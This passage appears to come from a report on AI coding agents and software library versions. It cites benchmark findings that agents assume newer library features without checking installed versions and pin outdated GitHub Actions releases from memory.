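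*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found similar results on 178 Python tasks in which the new version was already installed. GPT-5.4 in Codex solved 44.4% of the tasks, and 48.6% when its prompt encouraged it to search the web. In another agent system, web search helped five of eight models and hurt the other three.

These failure rates include errors unrelated to versions, but BeyondSWE also describes a clear version error. An agent was working on a testing tool for Django, a web framework, in a project with an old version of Django installed. Without checking the installed version, the agent assumed that a Django 5.2 feature was available, searched for information about it and rewrote a method in the newer style, which broke the tests. The project's files contained the version information that would have prevented the mistake.

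An agent can also hide a version error by choosing an old version of a library. *YUL* (2026) looked at the versions that two coding agents wrote into projects. For GitHub Actions, which automate tasks such as testing, both agents chose outdated versions in all 30 runs. For example, they wrote `actions/checkout@v4` from memory when the latest release was v7.0.1. They rarely chose outdated versions when they used commands such as `uv add`, which look up the current release. If an agent installs an old library and writes old code for it, the code may run correctly until someone upgrades the library.
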